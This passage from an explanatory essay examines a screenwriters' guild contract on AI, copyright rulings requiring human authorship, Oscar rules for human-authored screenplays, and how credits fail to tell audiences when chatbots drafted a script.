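Under the amendment, a company that sells a license to train a commercial AI system on scripts covered by the guild's contract must notify the guild in writing. If the guild asks, the company must also meet to discuss the license and any payment, under suitable confidentiality agreements. The amendment does not guarantee writers a share of the money.

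The duty applies only to paid licenses to companies unconnected with the studio, for AI systems that the public can buy or use. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to tell the guild under this clause, but the guild can raise the subject at the regular meetings. The strikers' third demand, a ban on training, remains a matter for the courts, where the guild has supported newspapers and other rights holders suing AI companies.

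### Why studios want a human author

Studios had their own reason to accept a contract that recognizes only people as writers. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture made by his AI system, naming the system as its author. The judges pointed out that copyright law is written for authors who live and die, since protection usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years and a surviving spouse can inherit rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

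One of Thaler's arguments matters especially to film studios. The law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write for it, which is how a studio comes to own a screenplay. Thaler argued that he had the same relationship with his machine. The court disagreed because the rule makes an employer the legal author only of work a human has created. A studio can therefore own Quinn's script under this rule, but not a script written by a chatbot.

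The ruling does not bar copyright for works that people make with AI, and the judges did not decide how much a person has to contribute. The Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

This explains the reference to copyright in paragraph D. If AI wrote the scene in which the lighthouse keeper opens the submarine, a rival might be free to use the scene's dialogue in its own film, though it could not copy the finished film, with its performances and photography. Studios make a lot of their money from sequels and remakes, so they have a reason to want no doubt that a human wrote every scene.

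The contract cannot solve this problem. The studios and the guild can agree that everything Quinn produced with consent is her literary material, but their agreement does not bind the Copyright Office. She could be paid and credited for writing a whole script but count as the author of only a third of it under copyright law. The more accurate account of her work would then be in the copyright registration, where the studio has to identify the AI's part. That record is public, but almost no viewer will look it up.

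For now, the studios' interests coincide with the writers' because studios need human authors in order to own the copyright in what they sell. If Congress or the courts extended copyright to machine-written scripts, the studios would have much less reason to agree to the same terms in 2030.

### The Oscars require a human-written script

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. It told its members to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. For the 2027 awards, which cover films released in 2026, the *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) adds that "screenplays must be human-authored to be eligible." Acting awards are likewise open only to roles that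 humans demonstrably performed.

The Academy told NPR that its rules had always evolved along with technologies such as sound, color and computer-generated imagery, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). The comparison fits most of the work on a film, but it fits the writing award less well, because a sound engineer still has to operate the microphone, while a chatbot can do the writing that the award honors.

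The Academy's announcement does not define "human-authored". Quinn's lighthouse script is hers under the guild's contract, but the Academy might look at the machine's original draft and decide that the script is not human-authored. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, note that the Academy has not banned AI and has left its voters to judge whether humans drove a film's creative direction. Voters see the finished film and perhaps the script, but they cannot tell from either who drafted the script.

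The Academy reserves the right to ask for more information about how a film used AI and about its human authorship. The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* describes a stricter rule, under which producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" under penalty of disqualification. The Academy's own announcement contains no such requirement, so it is safer to assume that the Academy has only the right to ask.

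That right could still be effective, because the Academy has far fewer cases to examine than a conference or a preprint server. With two writing awards and five nominees for each, it could ask all ten sets of writers for their drafts and an explanation of how they worked, and spend a week on each. NeurIPS made much the same request about 123 papers. A writer who can explain why she cut a scene, and show the draft that contained it, is fairly convincing. But a studio's lawyers would probably prepare the answers, and the Academy has not announced what it would do with a script that turned out to be half machine-written.

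The deadline for most feature films passed on November 12, 2026, and the ceremony is in March 2027, so the rule has not yet produced a result.

### Paid writers and uninformed viewers

The best argument for Article 72 is that it does what the union's members wanted. It sets payments that anyone can look up, which keep a studio from using a cheap machine draft to turn a writer's job into a smaller one. Disclosure rules depend on people admitting something that may harm them, but Article 72 requires the studio to pay the writer in full whatever the machine did, and a union with the power to strike backs it.

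The studio must disclose AI-generated material to the writer, and the writer must ask the studio before using AI, but neither has to tell the audience. The same credit, "Written by Nora Quinn", may appear on a film she spent two years writing or on one she assembled in a week from a chatbot's drafts.

Defenders can fairly answer that screen credits have never been a full record of who wrote a film. Studios have long paid script doctors to rework dialogue without credit, and under the guild's own thresholds a writer who contributed a quarter of a screenplay can go unnamed. Credits have also always been partly a way to divide money. And film audiences don't depend on the writer the way patients depend on whoever wrote a drug review.

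But producers, like academic hiring committees, treat a credit as evidence of ability. A producer who hires Quinn because she admired the lighthouse film may be paying for a talent that neither Quinn nor anyone else has.

Some scripts also make factual claims that can be wrong. Suppose Quinn's next film dramatizes a real hospital scandal, and a chatbot, used with the studio's consent, supplies a scene in which a nurse takes a bribe, which never happened. Colleagues recognize the woman the character is based on, and she complains. She can write to Quinn, whose name is on the screen, or to the studio, whose name is on the poster. Quinn could have checked the scene against the court records, and the guild's guide tells members to verify anything a chatbot gives them. If Quinn didn't check, she can't explain where the bribe came from. The studio can cut the scene and pay damages. Article 72 leaves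 open whether the studio could recover the money from Quinn, or whether she would lose any of the credit that brought her residuals from the film.

A label could tell viewers more, and the guild has endorsed a bill in Congress, the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, that would support technical standards for identifying AI-generated content. But under the guild's own contract, a script drafted by a chatbot with the studio's consent does not count as produced by AI, so a label that followed the contract would call the script human-written. The 2026 agreement commits studios that belong to a streaming company to "facilitate a conversation" about naming writers in the service's menus, and if that succeeds, more viewers will see Quinn's name.
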